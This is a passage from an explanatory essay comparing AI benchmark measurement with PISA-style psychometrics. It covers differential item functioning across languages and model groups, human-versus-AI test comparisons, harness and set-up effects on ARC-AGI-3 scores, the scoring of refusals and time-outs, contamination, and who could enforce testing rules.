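Dhar and colleagues also tested individual items for differential item functioning (DIF). Most models are worse at Swahili than at English, so a simple comparison would make nearly every Swahili item look harder. The researchers therefore used the quarter of the items whose rank varied least across languages to align each language's scale with the English one, then tested the remaining items. On average, 48% of the MGSM items and 32% of the MMLU items differed significantly from the English version. In Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%. With so few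 models, a shift must be at least 0.55 units on the Rasch scale to be significant, so these differences are not trivial.

In PISA, fewer than 10% of items count as misfitting at the usual limits. The criteria differ from those used for translated AI benchmarks, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the benchmarks' language versions are much less comparable than PISA's. Dhar and colleagues recommend retranslating or removing the worst items, which would help if the translation is at fault. But if the models were trained on less text about a topic in Swahili, the item is fine and really is harder for them in that language.

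The researchers then used each type of item response model to pick the most informative half of the items in one language. They checked how well the short test ranked AI models compared with the full test in another language, using AI models they had left out of the calibration:

| Used to choose the items | Rank correlation, MGSM | Rank correlation, Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter (Rasch) model | 0.95 | 0.88 |
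| Two-parameter model | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Three-parameter model | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The more complex scaling models generally fitted the answers within a language better, but on MMLU they transferred worse to other languages. They favour items with high discrimination, which is the least stable item property. This is a practical reason to use the Rasch model, in addition to Robitzsch's argument that it follows the test designers' plan. But even the Rasch model wasn't necessary here, because choosing items by the average share of AI systems that solved them worked just as well.

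### One capability or several

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for variation that a single dimension misses in the scores behind the index. The analysis found one large component, which accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. A second component contrasted tasks in which a model operates a computer with tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on this second component were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.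 However, the component was barely larger than random data would produce. Missing scores were also filled in using those of similar models, which may have made both components look stronger than they are.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large component, either of which would produce high correlations. Models may have one underlying ability, so that a model that improves at anything improves at everything. They may instead have many separate abilities, which developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics. If the abilities are separate, a single scale works only as long as developers keep similar priorities.

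Differences between proficiencies can also matter for choosing a model even when the correlations are high. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) calibrated the benchmark on 1,000 openly available models and estimated a correlation of 0.965 between proficiency in science and mathematics and proficiency in the other subjects, similar to the correlations between PISA's old and new mathematics items. Yet picking the top 50 models by total score would miss about 11 of the 50 best at science and mathematics.

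The two findings are compatible because the models ranged from tiny to very large, and large models are better at nearly everything. People usually choose between models with similar scores, and among those the correlation would be weaker. If the spread of scores in the other subjects were 0.3 times the original, with the same scatter around the general trend, the correlation would fall from 0.965 to about 0.74.

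### Equal totals from different items

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, give an extreme example. They analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One of these tasks, Web of Lies, has 250 yes-or-no items. A model called BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their scores were 49% and 51%, so a Rasch model would give them almost the same proficiency, although they had no correct answer in common. Neither score is evidence of reasoning, since a program that always gave the same answer would do as well.

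To find less obvious cases, Luo and colleagues used an extension of the Rasch model:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b − d

Here d is the distance between an AI model and an item on a two-dimensional map. The program places models close to the items on which they do better than their overall proficiency predicts. Items with the same correct answer often ended up close together, so the researchers added a separate term for each model's tendency to do well on items with a particular answer.

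Removing this term from the scores greatly changed the ranking. A variant of Microsoft's Phi-3 and a DeepSeek model had nearly the same number of correct answers (3,253 and 3,239), but the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th place, while the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

That doesn't make the new ranking better. In a separate experiment with 17 models, Luo and colleagues made a similar correction for answer labels and compared the result with a test without labels. The correction lowered the rank correlation with that test from 0.98 to 0.88. Answer tendencies affect the models' scores, but subtracting them after the test does not recover the scores the models would have had on a test without this problem.

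### Newer and older models

The items that are hard for models that reason step by step might differ from those that were hard for earlier models. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing models released before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. In METR's data on long tasks, the newer models seemed to have gained most on the hardest tasks, but a Rasch model with a single rising proficiency predicted nearly the same pattern. Older models already solved most easy tasks, so only the harder tasks left much room for improvement.

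The researchers then looked for DIF in 1,055 programming problems, which people had labelled easy, medium or hard. They estimated the proficiency of 66 models using only the easy and medium problems, then used those estimates to predict success on the hard ones. The newer models did about 0.40 units better than predicted, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%. This is half the effect of the mistranslation in the earlier PISA example, but it applies to a whole class of problems.

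The estimate of 0.40 depends on the assumption that hard problems discriminate as sharply as the others. Meng and colleagues fixed the discrimination in advance because, when they tried to estimate it together with DIF, the direction of the effect changed with the program's starting values. If hard problems discriminate more sharply, the true effect is smaller.

Differences between developers may be smaller still. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, used models from five companies to help select difficult items. This could have put later models from the same companies at a disadvantage, if related models share weaknesses. To check, *M-GATE* rescored every model on items selected without a given company's model. With their own company's model left out, OpenAI's models did 0.014 points worse relative to the others and Google's did 0.022 better, on a scale where 1 is perfect.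 Both differences are smaller than the random error in one model's score. This suggests that the selection had little effect on total scores, though opposite effects on single items could have cancelled out.

### The argument against human tests

Invariance is even less certain between AI models and people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), argue that nobody should treat an AI model's score on a human test as a measurement of a human trait. Their argument has five premises:

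1. A test score gets its meaning from a statistical model that analysts have fitted to the answers of a particular population.
2. AI models don't belong to that population, so the item parameters may be wrong for them.
3. The trait itself may not exist in AI models, or may take a different form.
4. Comparing two groups requires measurement invariance. In symbols, F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ), which means that the distribution F of the answers X depends on the trait θ but not on the group g.
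5. Researchers rarely check this for AI, and when they have checked personality tests, invariance has failed.

Sühr and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire item on whether the respondent "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Among people, open-mindedness explains about 36% of the variation in the answers. When the researchers gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times, the corresponding trait explained only about 6%.

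This comparison is weaker than it looks because people differ in personality, while 100 runs of one model differ only by chance. We therefore wouldn't expect a trait to explain much of the variation between runs. GPT-4 gave the same answer in every run on 18 of the 60 items. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable.

Other studies of personality tests, however, support the same conclusion. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Invariance can also fail between language models. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), several models answered a 44-item questionnaire in the role of particular people. When the models had only those people's demographic details, the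 pairs of models compared differed significantly in how 17 to 22 of the items related to the underlying trait.

Achievement tests are different because their answers are right or wrong whoever gives them. An AI model's solution to an equation can be correct whether or not the model has anything like a student's mathematical proficiency. The premises therefore don't undermine a statement such as "the model answered 90% of these items correctly", but they do undermine the inference from a PISA score of 600 that the model can do whatever else students with that score can do. PATCH and PISA-Bench relied on student-based item difficulties for this inference when they placed AI models on the students' scales.

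### Do AI models find the same items hard as students do?

If questions worked the same way for AI systems and people, item parameters estimated from students would be a reasonable approximation of those for AI systems. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 openly available models with students on 1,053 multiple-choice items. About half the items came from the main national school assessment in the United States and the rest from Cambridge tests of English for foreign learners. For each item, they compared the probability a model gave to the right option with the share of students who chose it.

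The correlations were mostly weak. The highest, between 0.32 and 0.56, were for the easiest Cambridge texts. For some fourth-grade history items they were negative, meaning that the models were more confident on items that students found harder. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, and all the models had to answer immediately, so the results may not apply to models that reason first. But better models fail fewer items, which makes their answers less useful for identifying which items students find hard.

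Language models also do badly when researchers use them to estimate item difficulties for students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a Brazilian national test of 1,031 items, where ten models all underestimated the difficulty. In another example, the typical error was 1.90 units for items with difficulties between −2 and 2. Guessing zero for every item would have given an error of about 1.2 if those difficulties were evenly spread.

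Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, tested for DIF directly. They gave a 22-item chemistry test, which 931 Israeli school students had taken, to six chatbots, 20 times each. For each item, they predicted the chance of success from the score on the other items, then checked whether it also mattered if the test-taker was a chatbot. This method flagged ten of the 22 items, including these four:

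| Item | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation of matter | 48% | 98% |
| Oxidation and reduction | 37% | 80% |
| Diagrams of particles in a solution | 97% | 67% |
| Gas volumes, with an implied condition | 78% | 37% |
| All 22 items | 71% | 76% |

The total scores are close, but the chatbots would have fallen behind the students on a test with more diagrams. To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. Their method then flagged few items, and most of those were poor items that hardly distinguished strong students from weak ones.

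The main weakness is that the 120 sets of answers came from only six chatbots, so they can't be treated as 120 independent test-takers. Three of the six were older versions that did much worse than the new ones, so the trouble with diagrams may be more typical of chatbots from 2024 than of current ones.

### Placing people on Epoch's scale

Some researchers have tried to make Epoch's scale easier to interpret by adding people to it. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected published human scores on the benchmarks in the original Rosetta Stone paper and treated each group of people as if it were an AI model. On the scale of that paper, the results were:

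| Group | Capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

This order appeared only after the lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, mainly common-sense tests and visual puzzles. With all 38, the average human ranked above the domain expert.

The index produces this absurd result because it sets each benchmark's difficulty by how well AI models do on it. Suppose AI models do poorly on a puzzle benchmark, so its difficulty on Epoch's current scale is 140, and better on a science benchmark, so its difficulty is 120. Both have a slope of 0.1. Average people score 90% on the puzzles, which gives them a capability of 162. Experts take only the science benchmark and score 80%, which gives them 134. The experts would probably have done at least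 as well as average people on the puzzles.

Removing the benchmarks that cause trouble restores a sensible order, but that order is then no longer evidence that the scale fits people. Most groups also have only two to four scores. The "top performer" combines a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a top player on the GeoBench benchmark, so its capability of 4.53 doesn't describe any real person.

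The lab has since replaced the single scale with four, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks on a computer, and older question-answering benchmarks. The four scales predict held-out scores much better. But only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and at first each run of the program produced one of two different sets of scales. All the runs produced the same set only after the analysts added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new versions of an AI model usually improve on old ones.

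Even then, the position of the human groups remained uncertain. In all ten runs, the best AI models were ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge. On the puzzles, six runs placed them between the average human and the experts, and the other four placed them below the average human. The data end in August 2026, before the current leading models were released, so AI's position on the puzzle scale is already out of date.

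### Comparing only where items behave alike

A comparison can still be useful when invariance fails for some items. Analysts can restrict it to items that work the same way for both groups, or report separate results for different kinds of item.

Suppose models A and B take a test of 20 equally difficult mathematics items, four of which require reading a diagram:

| | 16 items without diagrams | 4 items with diagrams | Total |
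|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Model B | 12 | 0 | 12 |

A is ahead on the full test, but if the analysts remove the four diagram items, B leads 12 to 9. On the Rasch scale, A goes from 0.2 units ahead to 0.8 units behind. Someone who wants to know which model is better at mathematics might prefer the shorter test, but it would badly mislead an engineer who works with drawings. The profile is useful to both because it shows what each model can do, and readers can decide for themselves how much weight to give each skill.

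However, a profile needs more items than a single score does. A model with only a 47% chance on each diagram item would still get all four right about one time in 20, and B's lead of three items out of 16 could easily be luck. The restricted comparison has a different weakness. DIF is relative here too, so the diagram items count as the exceptions only because there are fewer of them.

The chemistry test shows how much this choice can matter with real data. The chatbots were 5 percentage points ahead of the students across all 22 items, and 12 points ahead (85% to 73%) across the 12 items without significant DIF. Both figures are correct for the items they cover.

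Sühr and colleagues partly accept this defence. They agree that benchmarks are useful for ranking AI models, and cite evidence that rankings often stay the same when researchers rebuild a test from scratch, even though the percentage scores change. But they say this stability holds only among models with the same training data, which rules out comparisons with people and most comparisons between different companies' models.

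### Why PISA's remedy is hard to copy

PISA handles DIF by giving an item separate parameters in the affected countries. To do the same for AI, analysts would first have to decide what the groups are. A student belongs to one country and takes the test in one language, but AI models could be grouped by developer, release date, the original model they derive from, or whether they reason before answering. Each grouping might reveal different faulty items.

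They would also need many more models. PISA requires at least 250 answers per item from a group before it estimates separate parameters. Meng and colleagues' programming data include 18 models from OpenAI and eight from Anthropic. The table shows how large a difference in one item's difficulty must be before it is statistically significant, even if we know every test-taker's proficiency exactly and the item's difficulty suits them perfectly:

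| Groups compared | Smallest significant difference | Equivalent change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 and 250 students | 0.35 units | from 50% to 59% |
| 18 and 8 AI models | 1.67 units | from 50% to 84% |

Analysts would therefore miss most real DIF between the two companies' models. They would also wrongly flag many problems, since testing 1,055 problems at the 5% level would flag about 53 by chance. Running each model more times would not help.

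There are more open models, but many are near-copies. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 leaderboard entries included 869 distinct models, which came from only 50 combinations of model family and size. Waiting for more models doesn't solve the problem either, because by the time a developer has released enough, its early models may no longer resemble its latest.

A more realistic approach is to estimate one shift for a whole class of items, as Meng and colleagues did for their 350 hard problems. This needs far fewer models, but someone has to define the classes in advance. If items within a class favour different groups, their effects can also cancel out.

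## What must be the same about the testing before two AI scores can be compared?

Even if every item works the same way for all test-takers, their scores are misleading when the testing itself is unequal. Suppose two AI models have the same proficiency, θ, but only one has a notepad, which helps it as much as an extra 0.5 units of proficiency would. Under the Rasch model, its chance of success is

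P = exp(θ + 0.5 − b) / (1 + exp(θ + 0.5 − b))

Suppose two models are equally proficient, but one is tested with a notepad that raises its log-odds of success by 0.5 on every item. It would then have a 62% chance of solving an item that the other model solves half the time. A model with no notepad and 0.5 units more proficiency would have the same chance on every item, so analysts can't tell from any number of answers whether the notepad or greater proficiency raised the score. If the notepad helped on only some items, they might detect differential item functioning. PISA tries to prevent uniform advantages like this before the scaling starts, with common rules for testing and a review of whether each country followed them.

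### PISA's rules and the 2025 violations

OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025) requires test conditions to be "as similar as possible". Students must be between 15 years 3 months and 16 years 2 months old when testing starts. The computer-based test lasts two hours, and trained administrators run the sessions. Countries normally have to finish testing within ten weeks and avoid the first six weeks of the school year.

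Many of the numerical limits concern who takes the test. A country may exclude at most 5% of its 15-year-olds, for reasons such as a severe disability or less than a year of teaching in the test language. At least 85% of the sampled schools and 80% of the sampled students must take part, although replacement schools can make up for a shortfall in schools.

After the test, an adjudication group, made up of technical advisers and a sampling referee, judges each participant's data against all the standards together. According to the OECD, the group did this for the 2025 round in February 2026. The OECD's *Important note regarding countries participating in PISA 2025* attaches a warning to six countries: Albania, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the United States.

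The OECD left Catalonia out of its international reports. Catalan News' *PISA tests* (2026) reports that the region had excluded 591 students, 23.2% of its sample, most of them because of a cognitive, behavioural or emotional disability. Catalonia's science average was 502, up from 477 in 2022. If the region had kept to the 5% limit on exclusions, about another 18% of the sample would have taken the test. Had those students averaged 400 points, Catalonia's score would have been about 482, the same as the OECD average. The 400 is a guess, and the excluded students' average can't be measured from the other students' answers. Murcia, another Spanish region, excluded 13%, and the OECD published its results with a warning that they might be too high.

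The United States missed the participation targets for both schools and students and also excluded too many students. The OECD estimates that, in the most extreme cases, missing schools could have shifted the results by 15.4% of a standard deviation in either direction, and missing students by 15.9%. If a standard deviation is 100 points, the two errors together could reach about 31 points, which is more than the 20 points by which the United States exceeded the OECD average in science.

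Albania never contacted schools with fewer than 21 eligible students. The OECD considers a bias of more than 7.3% of a standard deviation unlikely, yet it published no trends for Albania, treating it more strictly than the United States. Analysts can give extra weight to the small schools in a sample if too few take part, but Albania's sample had no schools that small.

### One model, two scores

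For an AI model, the counterpart of these test conditions is the *test set-up*: the prompt, tools, software, time and computing budget. Changing the set-up can affect a score more than switching between two generations of models. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

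The non-profit foundation behind the benchmark tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two set-ups. Its standard set-up gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses memory features built by the model's developer. In Astra's case, these preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories, which is called *compaction*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results, among others:

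| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning the testers request also strongly affects the score with the standard set-up, but hardly affects it with the adapted one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, but only with the adapted set-up.

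ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 100% without naming the set-up. In the same column, GPT-5.6 has 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 has 99.95% in September. Much of that jump comes from the change of set-up, since Astra's best standard score was 62.7%. OpenAI announced Astra with the higher figure, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised it for doing so. (A *harness* is the software around a model.)

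### Identical conditions or best effort?

OpenAI has a serious argument for the adapted set-up. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products, so the higher score is closer to the performance its customers get.

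ARC Prize defends the standard set-up as a consistent way to compare models from different companies, and believes a future general AI should be able to cope with it. But the same interface can suit one model better than another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, one point of dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

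The OECD faces the same choice with languages in PISA. It tests students in the language their school teaches in, and has specialists check that the versions are equivalent. Testing every student in English would be more uniform, but in most countries the science test would then measure English too. The OECD's approach is a good precedent for letting each AI model use its normal form of memory, provided somebody checks that the adaptation doesn't help with the answers.

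François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, he accepts general settings that are available to all customers and were not developed for the benchmark, but not software that was built to solve the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

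Identical conditions show how models perform with a given interface, which is useful to a researcher who wants to keep the surrounding software constant. Best effort shows what a model can achieve with good support. A customer usually wants to know that, and so does anyone checking whether a model could do something dangerous, because a poor set-up can hide an ability. But the score then belongs to the model and its software together. In a further test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, and for one maze game it built programs to find paths and predict the movements of guards, tools the human testers did not have.

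A best-effort score is comparable only with another best-effort score. OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and the 30.2% that ARC Prize measured earlier for Claude Opus 5 don't show which model is better, because Opus 5 had the standard set-up and played different, unpublished games.

Testers can run an AI model once under each rule, and ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores. But testers can't use the effect measured on one model to correct other models' scores, because the effect varies. The adapted set-up added 36 points to Astra's score at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. An index that mixes scores from different sources, as Epoch's does, can't remove such differences afterwards.

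### Refusals, time-outs and exhausted budgets

The rules also have to cover missing answers. PISA counts a skipped item as wrong, while TIMSS stopped doing so in 2023. Fishbein and colleagues cite research showing that counting blanks as wrong underestimates students' proficiency. But TIMSS kept the old rule for the few countries that still tested on paper that year, because the item parameters came from 2019 data scored that way. Changing the rule without recalibrating the items would have made the trends unreliable.

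How testers treat missing answers can matter a great deal for AI models. A model that answers 90 of 100 items and gets 72 right scores 72% if missing answers count as wrong and 80% if testers ignore them. Ignoring them also gives developers an incentive, which students don't have, to train a model to answer only when it is sure. A model that attempted 50 items and got 48 right would score 96%.

The TIMSS method wouldn't solve this because it relies on the observation that students who leave blanks tend to be weaker. An AI model's refusals depend largely on its developer's safety rules, and a stronger model may refuse more often. If the score is meant to measure how useful the model is to its users, a refusal should count as a failure. If it is meant to measure what the model knows, testers should report refusals separately, since a model that declines a chemistry question may know the answer.

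How testers should treat a time-out depends on its cause. If the developer's server fails, they should repeat the item, as they would for a student whose computer had crashed. If the model is too slow or uses up its budget, it has failed under the stated limits. PISA ignores items that a student didn't reach, but for AI that rule would reward wasteful models. A model that used its whole budget on the first 60 of 100 items and solved 54 of them would score 90% instead of 54%.

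ARC Prize uses several of these rules. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts tasks as incorrect if a model doesn't complete the test. According to its *Benchmarking Agent*, the software gives the model another try if a structured reply is invalid. ARC Prize may leave out a level of reasoning effort, and explain why, if repeated time-outs prevent a reliable result. Leaving it out avoids blaming the model for a technical fault, but a customer might want to know how often the service fails.

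Its budget rule is less clear. The testing policy limits the cost of a run to $10,000, yet the reported costs for Astra on the unpublished tasks range from about $17,000 to $50,000. The most expensive run used the standard set-up with no reasoning, and cost nearly twice as much as running at maximum effort. A reasoning setting therefore can't replace a spending limit, and a fair comparison has to state the money or computing time each model used.

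### Secrecy and contamination

Equal conditions are of little use if one test-taker has already seen the questions. The OECD warns that, in the extreme case, PISA results would measure only how well students had memorised the questions. Under its standards, only approved staff may see the test, except for students during the session. Schools may show students released questions so that they know what to expect, but may not assemble them into practice tests or hold training sessions to raise scores.

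Many AI benchmarks are public, and developers collect much of their training text from the internet, so test items can get into that text. This *contamination* is a form of differential item functioning that favours the models that have seen the item. If most of the models used for calibration have seen it, the item will look easy, and the answers will not reveal the problem.

ARC Prize publishes some tasks and keeps two other sets unpublished. Only a few trusted parties have access to the "private" set, which is used for the ARC Prize competition. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a separate "semi-private" set, because each test sends the tasks to the developer's computers. Developers must agree not to retain the tasks. ARC Prize acknowledges that some may still leak over time, and plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

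Testers can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on public and unpublished tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, both with the official software. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, so the higher score on them could be a sign of contamination. The evidence is weak, though, because OpenAI mentions only 25 public games, and a few lucky successes could account for 5 or 6 points. When ARC Prize verifies outside entries, it accepts a difference of up to 15 points for ARC-AGI-3, compared with 3 points for ARC-AGI-2.

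A human comparison group would make such evidence stronger. If people scored 5 points higher on the public tasks than on the secret ones and a model scored 15 points higher, the extra 10 points would suggest that the model had an advantage people lacked. The method fails if both sets have leaked, or if the model solves nearly everything in both. Larger comparisons haven't settled how common the problem is. Akhtar and colleagues had only four benchmarks with secret items, and Ho and colleagues' check on the benchmarks that developers advertise was inconclusive.

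When test items are kept secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Land and Bikel could find mislabelled items only because they had the questions and the models' answers. PISA reduces this problem by letting national teams review the items in confidence and by releasing some items later.

### Who could enforce the rules?

Several bodies share the work of running PISA. A board representing the 38 OECD countries, Brazil and Thailand sets the priorities, and the OECD's staff manage the programme. Contractors develop the test and normally draw the sample of schools, and a centre in each country organises the testing. The board's members oversee a test that ranks their own countries, but they approve the standards before anyone knows the results. The OECD's main sanction is to refuse to publish a score as comparable, as it did with Catalonia's.

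No organisation has such authority over AI scores in general, but ARC Prize has set up a similar system for its own benchmark. An academic panel reviews its methods, and staff with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about that company's results. ARC Prize publishes results within 30 days of a model's release, whether or not its sponsors like them, and can remove results or ban a company that breaks the rules. It awards its verification badge only for scores on hidden tasks.

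These protections have limits. AI companies are among the foundation's donors, though it discloses them and gives them no say over the tests. The panel reviews the policy but not every result. ARC Prize began reporting the adapted set-up for Astra about a month after OpenAI complained about GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The change was reasonable, and the foundation labels both results in its analysis, but rules agreed in advance are easier to trust. In PISA, for example, a country can drop an optional part of the test after the field trial but can't add one.

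Government institutes could depend less on the companies' money. In the United States, according to ARC Prize, the White House has asked the standards agency NIST, its AI centre CAISI, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to lead work on the science of evaluation. Their mandate covers developing methods and test facilities, but not ruling on whether two published scores are comparable. A national institute would also face suspicion when it compared its own country's models with foreign ones, which gives an international board with outside contractors, like PISA's, an advantage. Independent evaluators such as ARC Prize and Epoch AI can act faster, but they need the developers' cooperation to test a model before its release.

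### League tables and teaching to the test

Even well-enforced rules don't remove the temptation to prepare for a test. Critics of international league tables argue that the tables encourage governments to concentrate on what the tests cover and neglect the rest. PISA guards against this by keeping its items secret, banning training sessions and attaching no consequences to a student's result. This prevents drilling on particular items, but a government can still rewrite its curriculum with PISA in mind. That is hardly a fault if students get better at applying mathematics to real problems as a result. TIMSS tests what schools set out to teach, so teaching the tested content is normal. The criticism is stronger for subjects that neither programme tests, such as history or music.

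Ranks can also mislead readers about progress. Chalkbeat reports that the United States has moved up the PISA rankings largely because other countries' scores have fallen faster, while its own mathematics and reading scores are at or near their lowest. OECD's *PISA 2025 Insights and interpretations* (2026) sorts countries into ten groups by their averages, which draws less attention to differences of one or two places.

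AI developers have a stronger incentive than schools to prepare for a particular test, because a high score helps to sell a model, and they can train for a benchmark directly. ARC Prize tells developers not to use its evaluations as a development tool, and keeping tasks secret stops them from memorising the answers, but neither measure prevents them from training for the format. Faisal reports that the best score on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles in ARC Prize's competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. The entrants had designed their programs for this type of puzzle. The programs solved puzzles they had not seen before, but their scores are little evidence of how well they would solve other kinds of problem.
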